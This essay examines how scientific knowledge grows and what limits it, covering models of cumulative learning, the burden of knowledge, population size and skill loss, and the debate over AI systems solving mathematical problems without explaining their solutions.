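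The rate also depends on what one counts. In an earlier paper, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted the works that later papers cite and found that growth had sped up from under 1% a year to 8–9%. Some of this acceleration is probably an illusion, as in the milestone lists, because old papers that nobody cites any more drop out of the count. Publications in the Web of Science, a large database, grew by only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012.

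### More papers or more knowledge?

Most of the growth in papers comes from growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that, after adjusting for shared authorship, individuals published no more than their predecessors, and mostly less. Price pointed out that the number of scientists cannot keep growing exponentially. The world has roughly ten million researchers, and if their number doubled every 14 years, everyone on Earth would be a researcher in about 136 years.

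Papers also differ in how much they contribute. *The Rate of Growth of Mathematics During Four Centuries* (1968) mentions Price's suggestion that low-grade work doubles in about ten years and work of very high quality in about twenty. Over a century, the low-grade work would then grow 1,024-fold and the very high-quality work 32-fold. If Price was right, important knowledge still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than the literature as a whole. Bornmann and colleagues warn that more publications need not mean more usable knowledge, partly because researchers can split one result into several papers.

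Hawking estimated that someone who read a book a day would need 15,000 years to read a whole national library. Nobody could do that, but only the part that newcomers must read could slow the growth of knowledge.

### Learning before adding

Mesoudi built a model of this problem in which knowledge is a sequence of steps, and nobody can learn a step without knowing the one before. Each person has 1,000 units of effort to use over a lifetime. Copying a step from the previous generation takes 5 units, and an attempt to invent a new one takes 10. Roughly half the attempts fail, so a new step takes about 20 units on average. People copy first and use whatever effort is left to invent.

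The first generation has nobody to copy, so it spends its whole budget on inventing and ends up with about 50 steps. The second generation copies these for 250 units and has 750 left, enough for 37 or 38 more. In this simplified version, if one generation knows $s$ steps, the next knows

$$s' = s + \frac{1000 - 5s}{20}$$

The third generation reaches about 116 steps, the fifth 153 and the tenth 189. Progress stops at 200 steps, when copying takes up the entire budget. (In the full simulation, steps also differ in quality and people differ in what they discover.)

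Mesoudi's best evidence that people learn in this way comes from mathematics. British children learn counting and arithmetic, which the Babylonians had worked out by about 2000 BC, when they are five to seven. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus, which dates from the seventeenth century, at 16 to 18. A master's student of about 22 reaches measure theory, which dates from around 1900, and learns almost nothing more recent.

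But mathematics is an extreme case. A biology student can start with the double helix of 1953 and skip most of what earlier biologists believed about heredity. Even mathematics students skip some older methods, since children learn to calculate in base 10 without first learning the Babylonians' base 60.

### What raises the ceiling?

In this version of the model, the ceiling is the effort a person can spend on learning in a lifetime divided by the effort needed to copy one step. Doubling the first or halving the second would raise the ceiling from 200 steps to 400. Making invention easier gets people to the ceiling sooner but hardly raises it.

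A larger population helps knowledge grow only up to a point. In Mesoudi's simulations, larger populations found better versions of each step, but the benefit stopped at about 100 people if learners picked the best version of every step, and at about 1,000 if they copied everything from the most successful person. The limit arose because each person still had only one lifetime to learn in.

Knowledge can also make further learning and inventing easier, as printing and better instruments did. When Mesoudi included this effect in his model, knowledge grew slowly, then took off, then levelled off, much as Price had predicted. It levelled off because Mesoudi never let the effort of copying a step fall below one unit. He says that without this minimum, accumulation would continue to infinity. The ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that every step will always take every learner some effort.

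Black-boxing weakens that assumption. If someone packages ten steps so that others can use them with the effort of learning one, a budget of 1,000 units covers 2,000 steps instead of 200. Packages can also go inside larger packages, like the subassemblies in Hora's watches, so there is no obvious limit to how much a person can build on. But how much one person can improve is still limited, because improving what is inside a package usually requires learning the ten steps.

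Specialisation also helps, by letting people learn different things. Everyone in Mesoudi's model learns the same sequence of steps, which he acknowledges is a limitation. If everyone instead learned the same first 100 steps and then chose one of 1,000 specialities, each speciality could add 100 steps before its members could learn no more. Society could then know 100,100 steps, although nobody would know more than 200.

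This doesn't make any speciality deeper, though, and some problems need the most advanced steps of two specialities. One person would have to learn 300 steps to combine them, which would take 1,500 units, or one and a half lifetimes. Two people could do it together if they can explain enough of their work to each other.

### Are discoveries getting harder?

If the burden of learning is growing, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams. The economist Benjamin Jones tested this with American patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each decade, inventors' average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the average team size by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields.

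Mesoudi describes another of Jones's studies, of 294 Nobel laureates and great inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make their major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000 because they became productive later. The laureates' average age on receiving a doctorate rose by four years. Longer lives don't explain the shift, since productivity declined after 40 in the same way in both periods.

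This fits the burden of knowledge well, but other things could also delay careers and enlarge teams. Universities may require longer doctorates than the subject needs, and young scientists may spend years in junior posts because there are too few senior ones. Teams may grow because equipment has become expensive, or because laboratories now list technicians as authors. Periods when old knowledge suddenly matters less provide a better test. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that physicists made their great discoveries unusually young during the quantum revolution of the 1920s, when much of what older physicists knew had become less useful. We would expect this if the time spent learning existing knowledge delays discovery, and it also shows that the burden can shrink.

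In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity. They divided the growth rate of a quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole American economy, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years, so keeping growth steady would mean doubling the research effort that often.

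The main objection is that constant percentage growth is a very demanding standard. After 21 doublings, the next doubling adds about two million times as many transistors as the first one did. With 18 times as many researchers, each adds over 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in the 1970s, so by that measure research productivity has risen enormously. Neither measure is entirely right, because users gain something from each doubling, but they don't gain a hundred thousand times more from the latest than from the first.

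In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon similarly argues that productivity across the whole economy has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. This would soften Bloom's result but not overturn it. American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, so constant gains would still mean a steep decline in the gain per unit of effort. A more basic problem is that economic productivity is a poor measure of knowledge. Discovering a distant planet, for example, adds to knowledge without raising productivity.

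Even if progress does take more effort, the reason may be that researchers made the easy discoveries first, rather than the burden of learning. Better teaching would ease that burden, but it would not create more easy discoveries. Mesoudi cites evidence that discoveries of new species and planets have been running out, which seems to be because the easy ones were already made. But discoveries in a field can also pick up again. Astronomers have now confirmed more than 6,000 planets around other stars, nearly all of them since 1995.

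### How many people does it take to keep a skill?

Populations can also lose what they know. Joseph Henrich published a model of this in 2004, in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck. If $\bar{z}$ is the average skill and $N$ the number of learners, the change in one generation is

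$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how far a typical copy falls short, and so how hard the skill is to learn, while $\beta$ measures how much copies vary. In a group of $N$ people, the best is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the mean, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. The next generation copies that person and typically falls short by $\alpha$. The few very good copies pull the average up, which adds the remaining $0.577\beta$.

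The skill holds steady when the two parts cancel, which happens at the critical population size

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values Mesoudi uses, the critical size $N^*$ is about 31. A group of 100 would improve by 0.059 per generation, and a group of 20 would decline by 0.021. If the skill were twice as hard to copy, with $\alpha = 0.4$, the critical size would rise to about 1,670.

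In this model, a large enough population improves forever. In Mesoudi's version, the loss in copying is proportional to the skill already reached, so skill again has a ceiling, at $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)/\alpha$. Raising the population from 100 to 10,000 would nearly double that ceiling.

Henrich's main case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the island's older layers but not in the recent ones. Tasmanians had also stopped eating fish, which their ancestors ate. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few people to learn from, so the harder skills decayed.

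The philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists rejected this kind of explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They objected that the models depend on learners finding and copying the best person in the whole population, whereas children in small societies learn much from their parents. In Mesoudi's simulations, population size had no effect when people copied somebody at random. Vaesen's team also argued that most evidence from hunter-gatherers does not show a link between population size and complex tools, and that archaeologists rarely have reliable figures for ancient populations. People in Tasmania may have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them. If they had used bone points to make warm clothing from skins, a milder climate would have made the points less useful.

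Some evidence favours Henrich. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had only 1,500. So population probably matters, but it is one of several influences, and Tasmania alone can't show how large its effect is.

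The danger Henrich describes remains in a world of more than eight billion people, because the relevant $N$ is the number who practise a particular skill. For some specialised lenses or reactor parts, that may be a few dozen. Specialisation therefore raises Mesoudi's ceiling but makes each skill easier to lose. Research effort also depends on the total population, which the United Nations projected in 2024 would peak in the 2080s. After that, doubling the number of researchers every 13 years would take an ever larger share of a shrinking population.

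### No end to what there is to find

The limits so far concern learners, but knowledge would also stop growing if there were nothing left to discover. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) argue that human culture is special because it has no such end. They point out that other inheritance systems also accumulate changes. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes some of her colony's fungus to start a new garden, and these fungi have changed a great deal over millions of years. But such systems can vary only in certain ways. People can combine steps into sequences of almost any length, with goals inside goals, so the range of things they can pass on seems unlimited.

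In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) propose that human culture was once bounded and became open-ended fairly recently in our evolution. They also consider genetic evolution open-ended. If they are right, open-endedness distinguishes human culture from the cultures of other animals and makes it more like biological evolution.

An open-ended culture, in which there is always more to find, can still stop advancing. The sequence of steps in Mesoudi's model has no end, but the people in it stop at 200 because they don't live long enough to go further.

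### Does AI remove the limit?

AI avoids much of the problem Mesoudi describes. An AI system does not have to fit its learning into a human lifetime, and once a company has trained one system, the company can copy it without teaching each copy from the beginning.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, judge that AI systems can already solve major open problems in many fields of the subject. One of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems, according to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

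The medallists nevertheless think the race to solve famous problems is bad for mathematics. Solving such problems was only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, but it used to be a good test because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they were ready for a textbook. If AI companies announce one solution after another with no proper explanation, mathematicians get the answers without the ideas. By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had made the same point in support of the earlier Leiden Declaration. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

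In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) explains why AI can solve a problem without making the ideas behind the solution clear. Current AI systems are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which may be correct and original but are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. Working through such a solution can take a very long time, and mathematicians get little credit for doing it.

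Human work can cause the same trouble. The mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki published a purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, but the wider mathematical community has been unable to fully understand it. Cohn says even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for.

Better explanations from AI would help, but Cohn thinks even a skilled teacher can't give deep understanding to a passive learner, because people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. If he is right, AI can reduce the time and effort of learning only to Mesoudi's minimum. Suppose mathematicians can absorb 100 major results a year and AI systems produce 300. After ten years, there would be a backlog of 2,000 results, which would take another 20 years to absorb.

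Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a single person to understand every proof. But the many specialists who built the classification each understood a part of it, while there may at first be no one who understands any part of an AI system's proof.

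The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects something similar in economics. Fewer economists may carry the subject's basic ideas in their heads, because an AI can give them the right answer. Cowen finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits for economic science. Cohn's essay suggests a reason for doubt: people who lack understanding often don't know which question to ask.

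The speed of discovery therefore depends largely on who chooses the questions. If people have to choose them, poor understanding will eventually slow discovery too. If AI systems can choose good questions and build on one another's answers, discovery could continue at full speed while people understand a shrinking share of it. Popper's World 3 would keep growing, since a theory can belong to it without being in anyone's head.

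Understanding a solution matters more in some fields than in others. Cohn calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all", but a patient would be glad of a drug that works even if nobody could explain why. In medicine, the bottleneck is testing. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but a trial may still have to follow patients for five years.
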